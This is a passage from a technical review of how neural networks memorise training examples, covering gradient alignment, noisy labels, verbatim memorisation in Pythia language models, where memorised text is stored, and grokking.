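In the first row, the sine of a small number is almost the number itself, so the layer is nearly linear and the angle stays at 60°. In the last row, the activations are as unrelated as those of two random inputs. With the 1,024 hidden units that Mehta and colleagues used, the activations would still overlap by about 0.03 by chance.

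In the bottom layer, σ doesn't affect the activation term, x·x′, but a large σ makes the gradient-alignment term vanish too. For an output with top-layer weights v, the sensitivity to hidden unit i is v_i cos(w_i·x), where w_i is the unit's row of W₁. The average product of two such cosines contains the same two exponentials, added instead of subtracted. A large σ therefore removes the effect of a step on one example on the other in both layers, through the activations in the top layer and the sensitivities in the bottom layer.

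For the network to memorise, the gradients must also stay nearly orthogonal during training. Mehta and colleagues found that, at large σ, the gradients for W₁ were tiny compared with the weights, so W₁ stayed close to its initial value. Extreme memorisation persisted over a wide range of first-layer learning rates and in a four-layer network.

With W₁ completely frozen, large initial weights still ruined test accuracy, but the network could no longer fit all the training images. This is probably because the hidden layer's 1,024 units give it only 1,024 orthogonal directions for 50,000 training images. An image's chance overlaps of 0.03 with the others typically add up to about 7 times its overlap with itself. Training W₁ as well gives the network another 3.1 million weights with which to separate the images.

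### Alignment within a class

To compare networks, Mehta and colleagues measured how well the gradients of different examples agree:

Ω = (average of g_i·g_j over pairs i ≠ j) / (average of ‖g_i‖)²

In Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy datasets, Ω at the start of training is 0.5 for the "real" data and 0 for the "random" data. Unlike the average cosine, Ω gives long gradients more weight than short ones. It takes little computation because it requires only the lengths of the gradients and of their sum. Mehta and colleagues calculated Ω within each class and averaged the results.

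On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), larger initial weights lowered both Ω and test accuracy, and the two were strongly related. The drop in accuracy can't be attributed to alignment alone, because σ also affects how far the weights move relative to their starting values. Reducing σ below a certain point made the activations more aligned but didn't improve test accuracy further.

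A small convolutional network had higher test accuracy than the simple network, and its last hidden layer's activations were more aligned. Alignment was higher still in two standard deep image classifiers. Shuffling the labels lowered the alignment.

With ReLUs instead of sines, larger initial weights lowered test accuracy and alignment by less, and accuracy levelled off above chance. Multiplying W₁ by ten multiplies a ReLU layer's activations by ten but leaves the angles between them unchanged. Mehta and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss function instead. Very small outputs give every class the same probability, so two images of the same class have identical error vectors. Very large outputs put almost all the probability on one class. If the network mistakes one dog for a cat and another for a truck, their error vectors share the −1 for "dog" but have the +1 in different places,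 so their cosine is 0.5. This fall from 1 to 0.5 is smaller than the fall to zero in the sine network, which fits the smaller drop in accuracy and alignment.

### Why shuffled labels cancel early in training

Random labels can lead to memorisation even when the network treats similar images alike. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how by splitting the gradient according to its dependence on the labels. The error vector is p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. For the last-layer weights of class c, this splits the average gradient into two parts:

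- label-dependent part: −average of y_c(a − ā)
- label-independent part: +average of p_c(a − ā)

Here a is an image's activation vector at the last layer and ā is the average activation vector over the dataset.

At the start of training, p_c is nearly the same for every image, so the label-independent part is approximately a constant times the average of a − ā, which is zero. The label-dependent part sums a − ā over the images labelled c. If the labels are correct, these images share features, so their activations differ from the average in similar ways and the differences add up. If the labels are shuffled, the images are a random selection and the differences mostly cancel.

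Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 with half the labels shuffled. Each label was therefore attached to about 250 images at random, and the average of 250 unrelated vectors is only about 6% as long as a typical one. Early in training, the label-dependent gradient from the correctly labelled images was much larger than that from the images with shuffled labels. The network even assigned many of the latter to their true classes, although every step on those images pushed it towards the shuffled label.

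The gradients cancel between examples, though individually they are not small. Suppose there are two classes and two images have almost identical activations. At the start of training, their error vectors have a cosine of 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. A step on one image has a large effect on the other, but with random labels it is as likely to raise the other's loss as to lower it. Memorisation here comes from the loss-derivative term, whose sign is unrelated to how similar the images are.

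### Why the wrong labels dominate later

Once the network fits the correct labels, most of the total error can come from a small number of mislabelled examples. In a two-class problem, suppose the network gives every image's true class a probability of 0.99. A correctly labelled image then has an error of size 0.01, and a mislabelled one has an error of size 0.99. If 10 images in 100 have the wrong label, their errors add up to 9.9, compared with 0.9 for the other 90.

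Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that this happens even in a linear classifier. Their data form two clusters in a space with slightly fewer dimensions than there are examples, and a fixed share of the labels is random. At first, all the errors are about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the gradient. The classifier gets better at predicting the true classes, even those of the mislabelled points. As it does, the errors shrink on the correctly labelled points and grow on the others. The gradient then turns towards directions orthogonal to the one that separates the clusters, and there are enough of these for the classifier to fit every wrong label.

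Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured the same imbalance in a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. The total gradient from the mislabelled images was about as long as the total from all the others. The two totals pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels. These findings are linked because the overall gradient was much shorter than either total, and two vectors that almost cancel must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions.

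*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer convolutional network also learns in these two stages. Each input contains a signal that reveals the class and a patch of random noise. The network first learns the signal, and later fits some of the wrong labels using the noise patches. In the theorem, test error then rises to at least half the rate of wrong labels in whichever class has the lower rate. But each test input in this analysis contains one of the training noise patches, with new random noise of the same variance added. Memorisation might do much less harm if the test patches were entirely new, because they would be almost orthogonal to the memorised ones.

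The order is common but not universal. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) states that networks "often" learn consistent structure first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite when they trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 using the whole training set at every step. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones with each of the several optimisers they tried.

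Part of the reason may be that correct labels have no early advantage in this task. Over the full addition table, each number appears equally often with every answer, so no single input feature predicts the label even when all the labels are correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and Lu saw the same order on handwritten digits, where individual pixels help predict the label. They suggest that a wrong label can produce a stronger training signal than a correct one.

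Liu and Lu also showed that a network can learn a general rule without using it in its predictions, so low test accuracy doesn't prove that the network has only memorised. With 80% of the labels wrong, the trained networks did badly on new sums, but test accuracy was nearly perfect when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights.

### Which layers memorise?

Stephenson and colleagues located memorisation in the later layers. After training, the early layers of VGG-16 still grouped images with shuffled labels by their true classes, while the later layers grouped them by the shuffled labels. When the researchers reset only the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training, test accuracy returned to more than 90% of its peak. Gradients in the early layers stayed large until well after the network had memorised the labels, so weak gradients there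 don't explain the difference.

Maini and colleagues found, by contrast, that resetting the final layers of their networks barely reduced accuracy on the mislabelled images. They also reset one layer at a time to its initial weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the frozen layers must have held the information. On average, they had to remove about 5 units or channels to change the prediction on a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. These units and channels were spread over many layers.

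The experiments also measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues tested whether the network's predictions on new images recovered, while Maini and colleagues tested whether the network forgot the wrong labels. A layer might harm predictions on new images without being needed to recall the wrong labels. In the VGG-16 experiment, 50% of the labels were wrong, compared with 10% in the other.

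A test by Feldman and Zhang suggests that the last layer alone does little of the memorising. When they retrained a 50-layer network many times on random parts of CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25. When they instead kept the lower layers from one network trained on all the images and retrained just the last layer, only 38 images scored above 0.25. The lower layers had already made each memorised image's activations resemble those of other images with its label, so the last layer could classify it correctly without having trained on it.

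At the last layer, such an image has a large, positive activation term with the rest of its class, so gradients measured there would make it look like a typical example. Similarly, the memorisation of random pixels did not show in the upper layers of AlexNet.

### Datapoint features

In a simpler network, we can see exactly what is stored when it memorises. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained a small network to compress inputs with 10,000 features into two numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. Each feature was zero 99.9% of the time. Only about 1% of input pairs had a nonzero feature in common, so the activation term at the first layer was zero for almost every pair.

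With small datasets, the two-number codes for the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one corner per example. The weights for individual features showed no clear pattern. Henighan and colleagues describe the network as learning "single data point features". With large datasets, the network represented five of the general features as separate directions, arranged as a pentagon, and mostly left out the rest. Test loss was highest at dataset sizes in between.

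A polygon can store the examples exactly if no two of them share a feature. Place the codes of T examples evenly around a circle of radius r, where

r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

The dot product of a code with itself is then exactly 1 more than its dot product with either neighbour. This requires a radius of 1.2 for 5 examples and 6.8 for 30. In the trained networks, the codes also grew longer as the number of examples rose to about 30. A negative bias can cancel the neighbours' contribution, and the ReLU removes anything smaller, leaving a perfect copy of the right example. A new input that shares no features with the training set has a code of zero, so the network outputs zero.

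Adam Jermyn, who replicated the work, found that networks switched to general features once each feature appeared in about ten training examples. Changing the weight decay didn't move this threshold, which is evidence against the idea that networks switch because weight decay keeps the codes too short. Networks can still memorise an example that is repeated. When Jermyn included one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network memorised it in place of one of the five general features.

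Henighan and colleagues call this a "naive mechanistic theory" and leave open whether it applies to real models. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they did find that a few images took up almost 100 times as much of the hidden layer's capacity as a typical image. These images tended to be odd-looking outliers.

Dataset size has a similar effect in a linear model that generates new data. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) measures memorisation as the cosine between a generated sample and the training example most like it. With a single training example, the cosine is 1. With n examples in a very high-dimensional space and no regularisation, it is about √(2 ln n / n), or 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.04 for 10,000.

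### How other examples undo memorisation

Whether a network memorises an example also depends on what else is in the training set. In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on sets that contained a few repeated target images. In one comparison, each target's class had 400 other entries. The generator reproduced 80.7% of the targets at least once when those entries were 25 images repeated 16 times, and 18.0% when they were 400 different images.

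To find out why, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of a generator on the same images, but only one copy was also trained on the targets. The difference δ between the two copies' parameters is the lasting effect of the targets. It changes the gradient of the loss on the shared images by about Hδ, where H is that loss's Hessian. Later steps on the shared images therefore tend to push the parameters back and undo what the network learned from the targets. Schioppa and colleagues' formula for retraining includes the same kind of term, but TracIn leaves it out.

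Yin and colleagues then swapped only this response between the two kinds of training set, while training on the targets continued. They gave the generator trained with repeated images the response from distinct images, which cut the share of its output that copied a target from 2.5% to 1.6%. The reverse swap raised the other generator's share from 0.4% to 1.2%. Memorisation therefore depends on curvature as well as on the dot products between gradients, because curvature affects how long an example's effect lasts.

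### The memorisation score and rare examples

All these experiments need a measure of memorisation that doesn't depend on gradients. Feldman and Zhang's leave-one-out score is one, because it compares only how often networks predict an example correctly when trained with and without it.

An example left out of training is an unseen example, so the average score over a training set is the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on unseen examples. The sine network with large initial weights has 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and roughly chance accuracy (10%) on unseen examples, so its average score would be about 0.9.

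Calculating every score directly for a dataset of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't, so the same runs gave estimates for all the images.

A high score doesn't mean fitting the example was a mistake. Feldman argues that natural data have a long tail of rare subtypes, and that a learner often sees only one example of a subtype. It can't distinguish useful rare examples from errors, so it has to fit both to predict the rare subtypes well. Suppose 1,000 subtypes each make up 0.01% of the data, and the training set has 10,000 examples. About 368 subtypes will appear exactly once. Together they account for about 3.7% of new examples, and a learner that doesn't memorise single examples may get all of these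 wrong.

To test this on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed the memorised training images that strongly affected predictions on particular test images. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost in overall test accuracy. Each memorised image had therefore improved predictions on very few others, as the near-orthogonal picture predicts, but the improvement was large. Near-duplicates in the training and test sets accounted for almost all of the strongest effects. More than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of these involved images that looked similar but did not come from the same set of photographs.

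Memorising the only example of a subtype helps less when many such examples have wrong labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that a later proof that memorisation is necessary covers only subtypes with one training example, and that it is uncertain how far the result extends to larger subtypes.

Memorised examples may also help with inputs that resemble none of them closely. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) proved that a linear model that memorises rare features separately can make correct predictions on combinations of them that never occurred in training (*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*). A test example with such a combination has a positive activation term with each memorised example that shares one of its features, so the effects of those examples add up. In experiments with neural networks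 on simple data, the ability to combine rare features depended on the network's architecture.

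## How are sequences memorised and forgotten when a language model is pretrained?

A language model is pretrained to predict the next token in a large collection of text. It may train on a given passage only a few times, with thousands of steps on other text in between. Whether the finished model can reproduce the passage depends on how much the steps on that passage lowered its loss, and how much of that reduction the steps on other text undid.

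### Recitation and recollection

To test for verbatim memorisation, researchers often give a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and have it choose the most probable next token 32 times. The passage counts as memorised if the output matches the original exactly. Unlike Feldman's definition, this test doesn't compare the model with one that never saw the passage, so it also counts text that any competent model could complete, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

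In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the passages memorised by Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. They call a passage recited if the training data contain more than five copies of it, reconstructed if it repeats itself or counts upwards, and recollected if neither applies. Recited passages are mostly software licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate. They make up the majority of memorised passages at every model size, but the recollected share grows from 4.5% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

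In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin and colleagues examined gradients to find out why a language model retains some passages after training on a few copies but needs many copies of others.

### Simulated steps on 128 passages

The study covered six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, it sampled 32 recited passages, 32 recollected passages and two control groups of 32 passages that the final model had not memorised. Each passage in the first control group had more than five copies, and each in the second had at most five. The samples excluded code and repetitive text.

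Finding every real occurrence of these passages in the training data would have been slow, so the study simulated one training step at each of 33 checkpoints. The batch contained the sampled passages and 1,024 sequences from the end of the training data, which only the last checkpoint could have seen. The study used the ExPLAIND formula to divide the change in each passage's loss among the passage itself, the other data and weight decay. The results therefore describe the effect a copy of the passage would have had at that point in training, rather than the effect of the real copies.

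Each share of the change is minus the product of two lengths and a cosine, as in the split described earlier. Eichin and colleagues call the length of the passage's averaged gradient *test sensitivity*, the length of one source's part of the step *update magnitude*, and the cosine between the two *directional alignment*. With a single output, the size of the loss derivatives affects only the lengths, but a language model's output has one entry per token, so the error vectors also help determine the angle. A negative cosine can mean that two texts continue similar contexts with different words, or that they use some layer in opposite ways.

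A passage's alignment with its own update, or self-alignment, is 1 for any passage when the update is a short step of plain gradient descent on that passage alone. AdamW lowers it by dividing each parameter's step by a different number. For example, if the gradient is (10, 1) and the divisors are 10 and 0.1, the update is proportional to (1, 10), and its cosine with the gradient is 20/101, or about 0.2. Changes in the gradient along the step can lower self-alignment further. Self-alignment therefore measures how efficiently AdamW lowers the loss on that passage as it moves the parameters, and it can differ between two passages with the same loss.

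### Why repeated text needs repeating

The four groups differed clearly in Pythia-1B, the model that Eichin and colleagues examined most closely.

| Group | Copies | Self-alignment | Alignment with other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | 0.3–0.4 | increasingly negative from step 256 |
| Recollected | at most 5 | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Duplicated controls | more than 5 | about 0.18 | near zero |
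| Other controls | at most 5 | about 0.18 | near zero |

For the same two lengths, a step on a recited passage lowered that passage's loss about twice as much as a step on a control passage lowered the control's loss. But recited passages also had the highest test sensitivity, so other updates could change their loss more easily, and those updates tended to raise it. Weight decay also tended to raise it. Eichin and colleagues conclude that training on other text keeps overwriting recited passages, and that the model retains them only because it keeps training on new copies. They propose that recollected passages lie in directions that the other updates don't affect.

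Forgetting between copies could limit how much repetition raises a passage's log-probability. Suppose each copy raises it by 1, and half of the accumulated gain fades before the next copy. The gain just after each copy is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it never exceeds 2. If nothing faded, three copies would give a gain of 3.

Some of the pattern follows from the number of copies alone, however. Suppose copies of A make up a fraction p of the training sequences, and A's loss has stopped changing. For plain gradient descent, to first order, the effects of the copies and of everything else must then cancel:

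p‖g_A‖² + (1 − p) g_A·g_rest = 0

where g_rest is the average gradient of all the other sequences. The second dot product has to be negative, and the more copies there are, the more negative it must be relative to ‖g_A‖². For a passage with five copies among millions of sequences, p is so small that the dot product must be close to zero, even if the passage has no special protection. The duplicated controls suggest that there is more to it than this, because their alignment stayed near zero despite their copies. But the two duplicated groups have only the lower limit of five in common, and the recited passages may have had far more copies.

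### Forgetting in controlled experiments

Experiments that insert new text into training give more direct evidence of overwriting. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of OLMo, another open model, and added passages about invented people and places. The probability of the inserted facts jumped after each exposure and then declined. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of steps, so the probability fell about as much between 10 and 100 steps after the peak as between 100 and 1,000.

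In one experiment, a model was trained on ten identical copies of some passages and ten different paraphrases of others. Identical copies produced larger gains, but the model also forgot them faster. Halfway through the range of checkpoints tested, the decay constant for exact wording was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. By 2,000 steps, the gains were similar. This agrees with the finding that other updates work against duplicated text, and it also shows that the model forgets text it has seen only once.

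In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on data into which they had inserted passages, biographies and test questions. They chose at random which texts to insert and how often, up to 256 times. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When all the insertions came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Because the assignment was random, differences between the texts can't explain these results. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised the same insertions less well when the surrounding corpus was five times larger, as one would expect if the training steps between copies cause the forgetting.

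Forgetting seems to depend on training on new text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that even 12 repetitions of a benchmark question can stop having a significant effect if training continues long enough, and concludes that exposure to novel data is important for forgetting. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) found that models trained on a series of random strings lost earlier strings as they memorised new ones, although forgetting slowed as the number of strings grew.

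By contrast, an early study, *Pythia* (2023), found that memorised sequences were spread evenly over the training order, with no excess near the end. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that later studies with better methods did find an effect of order, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found detectable traces of the order in finished models. The early null result is less surprising if most memorised text is recited, because copies of such text are scattered throughout training and the position of any one copy is weak evidence of when the model last saw the text.

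Prashanth and colleagues found that copies of a passage beyond the fifth barely changed its chance of being memorised, which fits poorly with the idea that memorised passages need constant repair. But they used a regression on natural text, where the number of copies is correlated with the kind of text. The randomised insertions of Wei and colleagues are the better test, and in them memorisation kept increasing with the number of copies.

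### Is recollected text really rare?

The weakest part of the proposed mechanism is its account of recollection. In Pythia-1B, the average loss on recollected passages was lower than on the controls by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. If a passage has five copies at random places in the data, the chance that at least one falls in the first 1% is about 5%. Most of these passages had probably not appeared by then, so something other than exact copies must have made them easier to predict.

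Near-copies are a likely candidate. Prashanth and colleagues describe much of the recollected natural language as legal or liturgical, and suggest that the model memorises slight differences between versions of a common text. If so, training on the other versions would keep reinforcing the model's memory of the passage. Alignment near zero could then be an average of updates that strengthen this memory and updates that weaken it, rather than a sign that the passage occupies its own directions.

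Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that memorisation after a single exposure is probably an illusion. They examined the least frequent 6% of a sample of passages memorised by Pythia-6.9B. Just over half were templates whose variable parts appeared in the prompt, and the rest were variants of other texts, simple patterns or combinations of common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on the passage could already produce it.

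They then injected each new passage once and measured the longest stretch the model could reproduce. With batches of 128 sequences, Pythia-6.9B reproduced at most about 12 tokens, or 5 if they had shuffled the passage's tokens. Pythia's actual training used batches of 1,024, in which a single passage has even less effect. These results don't rule out true memorisation after two to five copies, which Eichin and colleagues also count as recollection.

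Selection may also be part of why rare passages seem durable. Eichin and colleagues chose the recollected passages because the final model could still produce them, so any rare passage that the model had memorised and then forgotten would be among the controls. Testing whether rare passages are unusually durable would require inserting them at known times in training, identifying those that the model learns, and tracking their loss afterwards.

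### What the simulated steps leave out

The Pythia checkpoints don't include the optimiser's running averages, so Eichin and colleagues set the momentum to zero and estimated the average squared gradient from 256 other sequences. They estimated the resulting error in the updates at about 4%, or below 10% if the gradients have heavy tails. The real average of squared gradients covers only about 20 recent batches and itself fluctuates by around 30%, so using an estimate of it is unlikely to have changed the comparison between groups.

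Omitting momentum matters more, because momentum delivers most of a gradient's contribution in later steps. Huang, Yang and Potts found that recall of an injected passage peaked 25 to 100 steps after exposure, and Chang and colleagues used a 50-step window to allow for this delay. Self-alignment in a single simulated step describes only the beginning of this process. If the passage's gradient changes direction as other batches update the parameters, the later contributions may reduce the passage's loss less, or even increase it.

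The effect of model size is also uncertain. In the larger Pythia models, weight decay and training on other data raised the loss on memorised text less, and in the largest, weight decay slightly lowered it on average. This agrees with the evidence that wide networks keep what they learn about rare tasks. But the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the decomposition on another family of language models.

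### Predicting which passages a model will memorise

If the alignments matter, they should help to predict memorisation before training ends. Eichin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the 64 memorised passages from the 64 controls. They used measurements from one checkpoint at a time and tested the classifier on held-out passages. The measurements were the two lengths and the passage's alignment with its own update, with the other data and with weight decay.

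| Pythia-1B at step 10,000 | Accuracy | Correct out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 84.4% | 108 |
| Decomposition alone | 75.0% | 96 |
| Both | 90.6% | 116 |

The decomposition therefore adds eight correct predictions to those made from the loss, which is encouraging but could partly be luck. The gain was larger for Pythia-6.9B, where accuracy at the same step rose from 77.3% to 88.3%, with 14 more passages predicted correctly. Large models also predict ordinary text well, so a low loss is a weaker sign that a passage was memorised.

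When the classifier was not given the loss, self-alignment was the strongest sign that a model would memorise a passage, and alignment with other data was the strongest sign against it. Once the classifier also had the loss, self-alignment added little, but test sensitivity and the alignments with other data and weight decay remained useful. These factors determine forgetting, so the accuracy they add supports the explanation's account of forgetting more than its account of self-alignment.

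The classifier also reached 67–69% accuracy with every set of measurements during the first 256 steps, when the model had learned very little, so it must have been detecting what kind of text tends to end up memorised. The 128 passages were chosen so that half were memorised. If only one passage in a hundred were memorised and the classifier were right 90.6% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised passages, only about 9% of the passages it flagged would be memorised. Biderman and colleagues therefore still list predicting which specific sequences are memorised as an open problem.

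### Where is memorised text stored?

In Pythia-1B, test sensitivity and self-alignment were highest in the lower layers. Feed-forward layers contributed more than any other type of layer to the self-alignment of memorised passages, and their contribution was roughly twice what it was for controls. The opposition between recited text and other data was concentrated in the lowest four layers.

Eichin and colleagues tested whether these measurements identify parameters that the model needs for recall. They added up each parameter's contribution to lowering the loss on the 64 memorised passages, then set the highest-scoring parameters in the final model to zero. Using scores from the first 2,000 steps, the model could reproduce almost none of the passages after two parameters in every 10,000 were removed. Using scores from later in training, removing two in every 100,000 was enough. The smaller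 removals raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. The researchers excluded the embedding table because removing its highest-scoring entries damaged ordinary predictions as fast as it removed memorised text.

Most of the removed parameters were in attention layers, even though self-alignment was highest in the feed-forward layers. One explanation is that many memorised passages rely on the same attention parameters. Recited passages aligned with one another mainly through lower-layer attention heads, which are units that move information between tokens. Removing the first head of the first layer in Pythia-1B left only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage reproducible. It also raised the loss on controls by about 0.25, so the head evidently has other functions too. No single head had this effect in the models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

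Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, reached a different conclusion about attention by removing hundreds of heads at once. They searched for heads that a model could lose without doing worse on a standard language test, removed them, and counted how many known memorised passages the model still reproduced.

| Heads removed from Pythia-2.8B | Passages reproduced | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) |
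|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| 396 that the test did not need | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| 396 at random | 4,326 | 18.30 |

Selecting heads with a second test, LAMBADA, gave a different and smaller set, and removing those heads left 6,995 passages. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. The two results are compatible if small models process many memorised passages through one head and larger models have several heads that can perform the same function.

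The random removals also reveal a weakness in all these experiments. The number of passages reproduced exactly can fall sharply even when little memorised information is removed. If errors are independent, a model that predicts each token correctly 99% of the time reproduces all 32 tokens in 72% of cases, but a model that is right 90% of the time does so in only 3%. Eichin and colleagues also used the same 64 passages to select parameters and to measure the effect, so their test doesn't show whether other memorised passages depend on those parameters.

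Even without any damage, results under the strict criterion can be hard to reproduce. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised, probably because tiny numerical differences between computers changed a few tokens. The length of the required match also matters. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared ordinary training with training to fill gaps in text. Models trained to fill gaps more often recovered short or partial matches, while ordinary models more often gave high confidence to long exact ones, so the choice of test can decide which method appears to memorise more.

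To avoid damaging the model, Huang, Yang and Potts trained two copies of Pythia-160M from the same checkpoint, one with injected passages and one without, and transferred internal activations from the first copy to the second. A transfer at a single place could make the second copy produce one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the second copy used its own weights for that layer, which had never been trained on the passage. The exceptions were a few lower layers, such as the feed-forward parts of layers 1 and 3. These exceptions support the emphasis on lower layers, but the results for the other layers suggest that much of the recall uses ordinary language processing. As with image classifiers, the apparent location of a memory depends on whether the test identifies the weights that changed most or the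 weights that recall requires.

### Does memorisation come before generalisation?

By step 10,000, Pythia-1B correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the second half of the memorised passages, when given the correct tokens before each one. Its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to slightly altered ungrammatical ones, levelled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorisation develops during basic generalisation, or even before it.

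Part of that 80% is generalisation, though. The model correctly predicted slightly more than half as many tokens in the controls, which it never memorised. Huang, Yang and Potts found that a model that had never seen the injected passages could predict about a quarter of the tokens that the trained copy had memorised. BLiMP measures only grammar, and a model can keep learning facts and longer patterns after its BLiMP score stops rising.

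Generalisation and memorisation are easier to separate in small models trained on artificial data, and there generalisation came first. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the examples with wrong answers, and it began to produce the wrong digits it had been shown only after step 5,000. Its middle layers still computed many of the correct digits afterwards. In a second task, removing an intermediate result of the correct reasoning also impaired recall of the wrong answers.

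Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used an invented grammar for which they could calculate the best possible prediction without memorisation. Knowing the grammar saves 14.51 bits per string compared with guessing uniformly, so any further saving on training strings must come from memorising them. In three small transformers, the savings on training strings and new strings first grew together towards this limit. In the two larger models, the savings on training strings later passed the limit while predictions of new strings got worse. The paper contrasts this with a proposal by Morris and colleagues that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise.

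We can't infer the order in pretraining from either artificial task. A wrong sum conflicts with the rule for addition, but a software licence mostly follows the grammar that the model is learning, so the same training steps can improve both its grammar and its memory of the licence. Better language skills also seem to make memorisation easier. When Huang, Yang and Potts injected the same passages at different points in training, later checkpoints memorised longer stretches, and usually memorised natural text better than the same tokens in random order. But Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, and say that no theory yet combines a model's spare capacity, its language ability and the competition from other data.

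## Why can generalisation arrive after memorisation?

Grokking is a long delay between a network fitting its training set and predicting unseen examples well. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) credits its discovery to Power and colleagues, who trained small networks on arithmetic. The usual test task is modular addition, such as addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. Researchers train a network on some of the 12,769 possible pairs and test it on the rest.

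*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) reports an example in a network learning addition modulo 29. The network had already reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs when its test accuracy rose from 0% to 100% between epochs 75 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). In other experiments, the delay is much longer, lasting many thousands of steps.

Generalisation after memorisation is surprising because the loss-derivative term shrinks as the network fits its training examples. If the error on a training example A falls from 1 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, a step on A has a hundredth of its earlier effect on an unseen example B. At zero error, plain gradient descent on A has no effect on B. An explanation of grokking therefore has to account for why some error remains on the training set, and why the resulting steps help with unseen examples when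 earlier steps did not.

### Circuits shared by many examples

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, made an early proposal that resembles the coherent-gradients argument but applies it to circuits. Pope calls a circuit general if it gives the right answer on many training examples. Steps on all of those examples strengthen it, whereas a circuit that stores a single answer tends to be eroded by steps on other examples. Pope suggests that small circuits keep merging into more general ones until they can merge further only by computing the true rule. As evidence, Pope points to the slow rise in test accuracy in one of the original experiments, which lasted from about step 30,000 to about step 800,000.

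Rohin Shah replied in a comment on Pope's post that the change would be slow in any case. Memorisation makes the training gradients tiny, so a network that had already found the general rule would still need many steps to switch to it. Shah also inferred that the memorisation must be incomplete, because otherwise there would be almost no gradient to change the network. For example, the memorising circuits might give the right answers a probability of 0.95, while the general rule could reach 0.99.

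If tiny gradients slow the switch, a higher learning rate should speed it up once grokking has begun. Tom Lieberum and Pope both tried this.

| Experiment | Learning rate partway through training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum, modular addition | 10 times higher | Grokking took about 150 steps instead of 1,700 |
| Lieberum, modular division | 5 times higher | The network lost its progress |
| Lieberum, combining permutations | Various increases | No benefit |
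| Pope | 10 times higher | Test accuracy never converged |
| Pope | 50 times higher | Test accuracy converged sooner |

Shah gave up the prediction. But the results are hard to interpret, because the higher learning rate also damaged what the networks had learned, and training accuracy fell sharply as soon as the rate increased. The addition experiment may also have included test pairs that were training pairs in reverse order, which would have made them easy.

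### The error that weight decay leaves

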